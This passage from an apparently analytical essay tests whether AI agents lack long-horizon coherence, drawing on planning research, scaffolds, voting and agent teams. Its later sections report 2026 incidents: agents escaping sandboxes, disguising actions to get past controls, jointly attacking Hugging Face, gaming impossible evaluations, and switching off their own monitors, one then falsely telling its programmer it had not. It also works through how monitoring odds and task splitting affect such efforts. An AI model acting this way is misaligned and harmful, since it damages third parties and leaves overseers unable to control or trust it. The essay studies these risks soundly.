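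Later estimates are lower. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people had rehearsed them and when people badly wanted to reach the goal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* puts the average effect in this analysis at 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Two corrections for bias in the evidence gave overall effects of 0.35 and 0.15. An effect of 0.15 puts the average planner ahead of only about 56% of people without a plan.

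Specific plans tend to work best for single actions. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women at a rural English medical practice, some of whom specified when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Of the women who made these plans, 92% attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others. Most of the women already intended to go, so they mainly had to avoid forgetting or putting it off.

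Planning seems to work less well for exercise, which has to be repeated. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) had one group choose the days and times when they would visit the gym over the next two weeks, while a control group recorded its past exercise instead. The plans had no detectable effect on visits, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a small one. Most participants nevertheless believed that planning helps.

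These plans therefore seem to help people start more than they help them keep going for months. They may also help most when self-control is weak. A meta-analysis of studies with children (abstract posted by IFP, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31, with larger effects for younger children and, in some analyses, for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

### Checklists

A checklist removes the need to remember each step. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a 19-item list introduced at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and each time confirms aloud such things as the patient's identity and whether any sponges are missing.

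The researchers compared 3,733 patients from before the change with 3,955 from after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper. That is about seven fewer deaths per thousand operations.

The study had no separate control group, so anything else that improved at the hospitals that year would have added to the apparent effect. We also can't tell from it which of the 19 items mattered. In Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), Atul Gawande, the paper's senior author, said the results pointed to substantial gaps in teamwork in rich and poor countries alike. If he is right, the list helped partly by making people talk to each other, as well as by reminding them of steps.

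Surgeons already knew how to do everything on the checklist. Checklists help capable people avoid slips when they are busy or distracted, but they offer little help to someone who lacks the skill or doesn't know what the next step should be.

### Two watchmakers

Dividing up a project reduces how long anyone has to persist. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. If the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

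Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption while either man is adding a part. The expected amount of work follows from two quantities. If p is the chance of interruption and n is the number of pieces in an assembly, the chance of finishing an attempt is (1 − p)ⁿ. An average attempt lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p steps, counting the step at which an interruption comes. Dividing the average length of an attempt by the chance of finishing gives the expected work for one assembly:

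Expected steps = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

Tempus has one assembly of 1,000 pieces. Hora has 111 assemblies of ten: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Chance of finishing an attempt | 0.0043% | 90.4% |
| Average attempts per assembly | 23,164 | 1.106 |
| Average steps per attempt | 100 | 9.56 |
| Expected steps per watch | about 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

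Tempus needs nearly 2,000 times as much work as Hora. Simon's own answer was "about four thousand times", which he reached by multiplying three ratios:

1/111 × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 3,600

Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per assembly. Simon's estimate also includes a factor of 20, because an interruption loses Tempus 100 parts and Hora about five. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts aren't interrupted, and those take the full ten steps. His average attempt therefore takes 9.56 steps, so the factor should be about 10.5. With the unrounded ratio of attempts (20,949), Tempus then takes 1,974 times as long as Hora. Simon's figure is about twice that, partly because of this shortcut and partly because of rounding. The correction doesn't change his conclusion that the time it takes to build something complicated depends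 greatly on whether there are stable stages along the way.

Better concentration would also help Tempus, but a larger watch could cancel the gain. If the phone interrupted only one step in a thousand, he would need about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120. If the watch also had 10,000 parts, Tempus would need about 22 million steps and Hora about 11,000.

The story shows a difficulty in estimating L. Under METR's rule, building the watch counts as one long task because the pieces have to fit together, yet Hora never has to complete more than ten steps without a break. A project can therefore have a large L but require very little persistence, as long as finished pieces stay finished.

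### Projects that outlast people

Organisations provide many of those stable stages. Simon observed that firms, governments and universities consist of parts within parts, like Hora's watches. He added that real organisations also have many connections missing from the official chart. No one person has to understand the whole project in detail, and specialists can work on different pieces at the same time.

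Written records keep finished work usable. When the Voyager 1 spacecraft began sending unreadable data in 2023, 46 years after its launch, engineers worked out a repair with the help of documents their predecessors had written decades earlier. Formal roles keep responsibilities covered when people leave. If one employee in ten leaves each year, a given employee has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of still being there after 20 years. An organisation deals with this by giving the duties, files and authority to whoever holds the job. The sociologist Max Weber saw this separation between an office and its holder as a defining feature of bureaucracy.

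Deadlines help with individual pieces of work. In one of Buehler and colleagues' studies, 62 students had an assignment with a deadline set by someone else. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. Finishing dates followed the deadlines closely, partly, perhaps, because teachers allow more time for bigger assignments. An outside deadline also needs someone to enforce it, and the 1963 opening date for the Sydney Opera House was only an estimate.

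Review can catch faults in finished pieces, a problem that Simon's story leaves out. If, to use invented numbers, each of Hora's 111 assemblies had a 1% chance of containing a fault he didn't notice, and any fault stopped the watch, only 33% of his watches would run (0.99¹¹¹). If a colleague inspected every assembly and caught nine faults in ten, and Hora rebuilt those assemblies, 89% would run (0.999¹¹¹). A colleague who tended to miss the same faults as Hora would help much less.

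Dividing the work also allows new mistakes where one person's piece meets another's. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another team's software treated the figures as newton-seconds, which made them wrong by a factor of about 4.5. Each team had kept its own work on track, but the project had failed to check that the pieces agreed.

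### Where the persistence comes from

Very few of these supports make an individual more persistent. Hora, for example, has no more stamina than Tempus, but he has arranged his work so that he needs less. Bratman's plans and Ainslie's personal rules come closest to making someone more persistent, because the person still has to remember the decision and stick to it. If-then plans also have to be remembered, but a cue such as finishing dinner helps prompt the action. Ulysses's rope, the surgical checklist, the engineers' files and the teacher's deadline continue to work when a person's memory or resolve fails.

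Someone still has to work out how to divide the project into parts, and Simon's story starts after Hora has done so. For an unfamiliar project, this requires knowing how the parts affect each other, and learning that is often the hardest step. These supports also don't supply missing skills. And they can keep a project going long after it has stopped making sense, because people may continue to follow the aim set out in files and job descriptions even if no one would still choose it.

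The supports are also harder to use for a project that has to stay secret. Ulysses's plan worked because his crew had agreed to it. If someone is planning a serious crime, their notes could become evidence, a reviewer could become a witness, and a successor could go to the police. Human plotters have to give up some of these supports or find colleagues who share their aim. An AI system would face less risk of exposure if its colleagues were copies of itself with the same aim and no human read its notes.

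## How far can memory, checking and teamwork extend an AI agent?

AI agents can write notes, check each other's work and divide a project among themselves, much as people do to finish long projects. The scaffold organises this, so a better scaffold could let a model complete longer tasks without any change to the model. Premise 3 of the inability argument assumes that this gain is small.

### What the measured horizon already includes

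METR measures models inside scaffolds, and uses two of them for most of its time horizons. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Many programmers use commercial scaffolds instead, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These give the model much longer instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and Claude Code also lets the model hand searches and planning to extra copies of itself. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these scaffolds lengthen the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in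 only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with barely changed its horizon in Claude Code.

The to-do list may even have hurt in one run, where Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. The researcher wasn't surprised by the overall result, because people who use these products mostly check in on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tasks leave it alone.

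This is good evidence for premise 3, but it covers only two models. METR also picks long tasks that don't split easily into short ones, so a scaffold that works by dividing up a project would help little on them. The evidence against premise 3 comes from projects that do split easily.

### Notes for the next session

A scaffold can get around a model's limited context window by ending a session and starting a new one, whose only record of the earlier work is what previous sessions left in files. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a project that relied on this. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Whenever an agent finished a session, a simple loop started a new one with no memory of the project. Carlini told the agents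 to keep files on the current state of the work, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of approaches that had failed.

Carlini's project ran for two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, but no agent had to remember more than its own session. Carlini didn't try the project without the notes, so we don't know how much they helped. Notes don't help an agent that ignores them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it ran a vending machine. They can also pass on mistakes, just as several newer models went wrong after inheriting the trading history of an agent that had drifted.

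Restarting agents can be useful. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes teams of agents at Cursor, which makes programming tools. The agents still needed periodic fresh starts because they drifted or fixated on one approach over long periods.

### Voting on every step

Notes preserve progress, but they don't make the next step more likely to succeed. Voting can. Several copies of a model attempt the same step separately, and the scaffold uses the most common answer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to go right, and a copy gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two copies are:

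0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

| Copies voting on each step | Chance of getting a step right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 97% |

With eleven times as much computing, an agent that would almost certainly fail becomes very likely to succeed, provided that its copies vote on each step and make their errors independently. Voting on whole attempts would fail, because only about one attempt in 38,000 would be correct and it would be outvoted.

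*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier research had found that the best models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and almost never with more.

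The researchers' system, MAKER, gives every move to a separate call to a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. It keeps collecting answers until one of them is ahead of every other by k votes. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For answers of normal length, the model's error rate was around one in 1,000. MAKER accepted an answer only once it led by three votes, so at that error rate a wrong answer would win about once in a billion moves. MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

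Requiring a lead also takes fewer votes than polling a fixed number of copies, because voting on easy steps ends early. In the 100-step example, a lead of four gives a 98% chance of success with an average of about five votes per step, instead of eleven. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than short ones.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers wrote the winning strategy into every prompt, so no copy had to work out what to do. Each copy needed to know only the current position and the previous move. The moves were all much alike, and the error rate stayed steady as the researchers added discs. Each move had one right answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted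 to test how well models carry out a plan rather than how well they devise one. In early experiments, a version of MAKER that divided up the work itself showed promise at multiplying large numbers, but that task is still very different from an open-ended project.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in dividing work so finely, because people can restrict and audit a copy that sees only one small step, and it would be harder for copies to conspire. But fine division would weaken the inability argument. If a scaffold divided a harmful project this way, no copy would need long-horizon coherence or a harmful goal, and only whoever planned the division would need to understand the project.

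### When the voters agree on the wrong answer

The errors in MAKER weren't fully independent. In an early check that ran 10,000 moves twice, the model never got the same move wrong both times. Over the whole puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Errors were much more common in long answers, with an error rate of around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

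A single step that most copies get wrong can undo most of the gain from voting. Suppose that on one of the 100 steps, each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer. A single copy would get that step right 40% of the time, but a majority of eleven would do so only 25% of the time. The chance of completing the task would fall from 97% to 24%, and adding voters would lower it further. Real software work probably contains many such steps, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time.

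METR suggested that Claude Opus 4 might be reliable on hour-long software tasks with a scaffold that, for example, takes a consensus of 1,000 samples. It still considered the risk of sabotage low, largely because such scaffolds are impractical and expensive, but also because it thought sabotage would require far more ability than hour-long tasks do.

The gap between such tasks and sabotage narrows as models improve. A scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon would have left Opus 4 far below the 20-hour bound METR later used, but it would take a model with a 16-hour horizon past it.

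### Trying again

Voting fails when the right answer is rare, but repeated attempts can still work. A model with a 1% chance of success per try has a good chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent tries:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Repeated attempts help only if something can tell the successful attempt from the failures, or if success takes effect without anyone having to recognise it. They don't help with an obstacle that stops the model every time.

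Failures can also have consequences. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of ending the effort, because someone notices and shuts it down. On any try, the model succeeds with probability 0.01, or fails and gets stopped with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Otherwise it tries again. The chance that success comes first is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%

Such an effort would last about 17 tries on average, so most of the 300 would never happen. Even monitoring that misses 19 failures out of 20 therefore removes most of the advantage of persistence. The chance of success would be about 50% if each failure had a 1% chance of ending the effort, and only about 2% if each had a 50% chance. When an agent tests its own code, however, nobody stops it for failing, and it can keep trying as long as someone pays for the computing.

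### Teams of agents

Running several agents at once saves time only if they can work on different things. Carlini's agents claimed a job by creating a file named after it, so that no other agent would start on it. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, but not when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the compiler the agents were writing for the rest, so that each agent had different files to debug.

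Cursor began with agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they held on to jobs too long and spent most of their time waiting. When Cursor changed how the file was shared, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Giving agents separate roles worked much better. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without worrying about the rest of the project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This allowed hundreds of agents to work on the same code. Lin found that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model or scaffold, and that it took extensive experimentation to get right.

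It also helps to have some agents write and others review. When agents translated the software tool Bun into another programming language, two reviewers checked each change. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), each reviewer saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume it was wrong. Reviewers caught mistakes that a compiler would have let through, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Because the reviewers were copies of the same model as the writers, they may have shared some of the writers' blind spots.

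### Bun, a compiler and a browser

The Bun project is the most impressive of the three. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and its creator, Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and mostly used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. At the peak about 64 copies ran at once, and in 11 days in May 2026 they produced a Rust version that passed Bun's entire test suite. Sumner also describes in detail the help that people gave.

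Bun estimated that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. That is roughly 6,000 hours, or several hundred times the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. However, the agents were translating an existing program, which already defined what every part should do. The tests contained over a million checks and worked equally well for both versions. The code was also split into 1,448 files, which the agents could translate in parallel before fixing the connections between them.

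Sumner spent three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before the agents wrote any code, and tried the process on three files. Two minutes into the full run, agents started using commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, so he had those commands banned. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins until he changed the reviewers' instructions. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days and checked that the tests were really running before he accepted the result. The agents corrected thousands of individual errors, but Sumner noticed when the whole effort was going wrong. Noticing such problems is an essential part of long-horizon coherence, and he did much of it in this project.

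The port is still known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on it since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code.

Carlini's agents worked without a human supervising each step, but he put most of his effort into building their tests and the rest of their working environment. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build a working Linux kernel, though on some computers it relied on GCC for one stage of the job. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks and tried hard to fix the remaining problems, but didn't fully succeed. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC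 does with none.

Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program. The improvement in Opus 4.6 suggests that a scaffold helps most when the model can already do nearly every part of the task. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner thought that rewriting and translating software was becoming work for AI, while design was becoming more important.

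Cursor's evidence is harder to judge. Its agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code, but Lin gives no test results showing how well the browser works. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks replacing the framework behind Cursor's own user interface. The new code passed early automatic checks but still needed careful human review. Lin also found that, under the same system, GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

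### Where support runs out

The Bun and compiler projects relied heavily on automatic tests. Carlini stresses that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. Many long jobs don't have such tests. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* points out that month-long tasks often involve dealing with other people or writing maintainable code, which a program can't easily score. Agents can check such work themselves, but only as reliably as they can judge it.

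How much this protects people depends on the harmful plan. An agent trying to deceive a security team gets little feedback, but one looking for security flaws in software can usually tell whether an attack works. METR has found that agents can already do work of this second kind that would take an expert days or weeks. For plans like that, a horizon measured on tasks chosen because they are hard to split up could greatly underestimate what agents can do, and premise 3 is at its weakest.

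Actions that can't be undone are a further obstacle. Carlini's agents worked in isolated copies of the project, where most mistakes did no lasting harm, although one agent accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running. In a METR task that allowed only a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used up most of them by running an automated script that didn't print the answers. Having copies of an agent vote before an irreversible action reduces careless mistakes, but the vote will be wrong if they all misunderstand the situation.

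Cost limits some techniques more than others. Taking 1,000 samples at every step would make most work far too expensive, but the compiler cost just under $20,000 and the Bun port about $165,000. On Bun's estimate of the human work involved, the port cost about $27 for each hour an engineer would have spent. A company can easily afford this for a project it wants. An agent working without permission would have to obtain its own computing power, and running 64 copies for 11 days would create a large bill that someone could notice.

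## What have long-running agents done outside tests?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. OpenAI was running the agents as part of a test, so they didn't have to hide the cost of their computing. Incidents like this help test the inability argument because the agents affected real systems and other people. Most of these incidents began in tests or inside AI companies, and the companies decided much of what outsiders could learn about them.

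### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had already seen a milder version of the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that July, describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

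In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's workplace chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions that had led earlier models to give up, then published the results on the website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

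In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a control blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and carried on. It told the user that it was getting around the control.

OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Testing a model that gives up at the first obstacle doesn't reveal what it would do after an hour of trying. Many controls also judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that led to an unacceptable result. The earlier models' lack of persistence had therefore protected OpenAI without anyone planning it, as the inability argument would predict, until OpenAI trained a model to persist.

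OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it well behaved for longer. An agent can forget a restriction and still remember its goal. In that case, limited long-horizon coherence makes the agent more dangerous, which the inability argument doesn't account for.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on them, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. OpenAI reported seeing no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It published this on 20 July, the day it worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running in a separate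 evaluation, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

### The Hugging Face incident

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet.

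Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up on these, and many looked for another way to get a passing score. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join these discussions.

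In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had exposed online. About 30 hours later, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. They then obtained some of its internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity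 on its own side until 19 July.

### A long project for short-lived agents

The agents' collective effort lasted four days, but many of them had little time or computing left. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent handed out hundreds of pieces of work, and at first it made about a fifth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point worked on something that traced back to the newer agent.

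Occasional resets wiped part of an agent's memory, but the messages on the board and any finished work survived. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing each other's plans. Some that were near the end of their runs agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from them. Wijk and colleagues thought that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

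In other ways the agents ran their project badly. They overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Within hours of starting to talk, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. They held off submitting these answers because they mistakenly believed that OpenAI used a program to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked another company largely to learn about this check.

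This poor judgement fits the evidence that agents are much better at work they can check than at strategy. It kept these agents from achieving their goal but did not protect Hugging Face, because a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a hopeless plan.

OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction or is limited by one person's attention. Premise 1 fails for projects like this one, which agents can divide up and hand on, because no participant has to keep the whole plan on track. The case is weaker evidence about projects that depend on a few difficult decisions. It also can't supply a figure for L, because nobody has estimated how long the attack would have taken skilled people.

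### What did the agents want?

To find out why agents joined in, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in how the evaluation scored them, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

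These agents showed no sign of a lasting wish for power. But 66 of the 100 were also interested in getting shared infrastructure or login details, often in the vague hope that these would be useful. Agents also shared tools that didn't help with their own tasks, to make the group more capable. People who worry about misaligned goals predict this kind of resource gathering, though here it was on a small scale and in pursuit of a passing score.

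Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, but these were exceptions. One agent reasoned that although the attack was out of scope, it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

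The test explains what the agents were trying to achieve, but not why they were willing to go so far. To find out why, OpenAI examined the models' training. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems they weren't meant to touch, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents can act on a habit like this without having a lasting goal, since every copy has the habit and any new task that seems impossible could bring it out.

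In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they used the instructions and scaffold of its commercial products.

### Signs that people missed

OpenAI's agents left the kind of visible signs that Anthropic's 2025 argument relied on. In late May, a team inside the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service they were using, and it went down. OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw it found and resumed testing on 7 July. The events that led to Hugging Face began the next day.

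The incident responders hadn't understood the agents' messages, so the signs didn't protect Hugging Face. The case doesn't contradict METR's judgement that agents couldn't sustain a large rogue operation against a determined effort to stop it, because nobody made such an effort until Hugging Face shut the agents out.

### Other cases from 2026

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed its cases in July. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during its own tests. According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), these included an attempt to trick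 a person into running malicious code.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of them critical. In one of these, a government website refused an agent's request for data on hospital beds, and the agent kept trying until it got the data. The agent questioned the ethics of its actions several times, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In another incident, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task.

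The most interesting of the four cases for understanding goals involved an agent that knew it wasn't allowed to use the internet. It found a way to connect, and kept improving this method after it had found another way to answer the question it was given, and even after it had finished the task. The task gave the agent a reason to start, but doesn't easily explain why it continued. It may have continued because of its own earlier steps, as agents did in the goal-drift experiments, or it may have come to value access for its own sake. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

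In early October, two incidents occurred during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat, took this as permission to switch off security alerts. The other removed its own monitoring while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

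Both agents could weaken their monitoring in a single step, so neither needed long-horizon coherence to do it. These small acts matter because developers now rely heavily on monitoring.

### How common is this, and what else might agents want?

We can't tell from these cases how often agents behave this way. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Both rates come from an evaluation with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, so neither applies to everyday use.

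In the UK institute's tests, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Cross. Outside tests, even the number of incidents is uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a September report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Companies also take time to find incidents. Most of the 19 on OpenAI's public list took place in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were until OpenAI has found and published their incidents.

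Any aims the agents didn't express are even harder to detect. The evidence about their motives comes mainly from their written reasoning. There are grounds for trusting it here, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, and the agents wrote openly about cheating and covering their tracks. They mostly wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. But an agent could have joined the attack for the reasons it gave and still had some further aim, since access to a company's systems is useful for almost anything.

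Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should answer such questions and could take weeks or months.

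Nobody knows what the agents would have done with their access to Hugging Face if they had kept running. Early on 12 July, while the attack was still spreading, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs.

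## How quickly does the argument expire?

The inability argument holds only while H is well short of L. H has grown for years, but L changes only when someone revises the estimate or gives an agent more access. The argument will therefore stop holding at some point, and we can estimate when from H's growth rate.

### Counting the doublings

The doubling time, d, is the time in which the best measured horizon doubles. If H is 2 hours and L is 16, H has to double three times, to 4, 8 and 16 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that takes a year. In general, the remaining time T is:

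T = d × log₂(L / H)

The table starts from the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR found to be at least 16 hours in a March 2026 evaluation. It uses three published doubling times.

| Required length L | Doublings from 16 hours | Months left if d = 89 days | Months left if d = 4 months | Months left if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
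| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

Counting from March 2026, the best model would complete half of all month-long tasks by January 2027 if the shortest doubling time holds, and by early 2028 if the longest does. For year-long tasks, the dates are late 2027 and spring 2030. The true dates may be earlier because the 16-hour starting point is a lower bound.

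The argument needs H to be well below L, so it fails before H reaches L. If a developer had required H to be at most a tenth of a work month, the limit would have been 16.7 hours. With a four-month doubling time, H would have passed that limit about a week after it reached 16 hours.

The formula applies to the best model available at each date. An existing model's horizon doesn't grow just because time passes, although a better scaffold may extend it. The dates matter most to a developer that wants to reuse last year's argument for this year's model.

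### What moves the date

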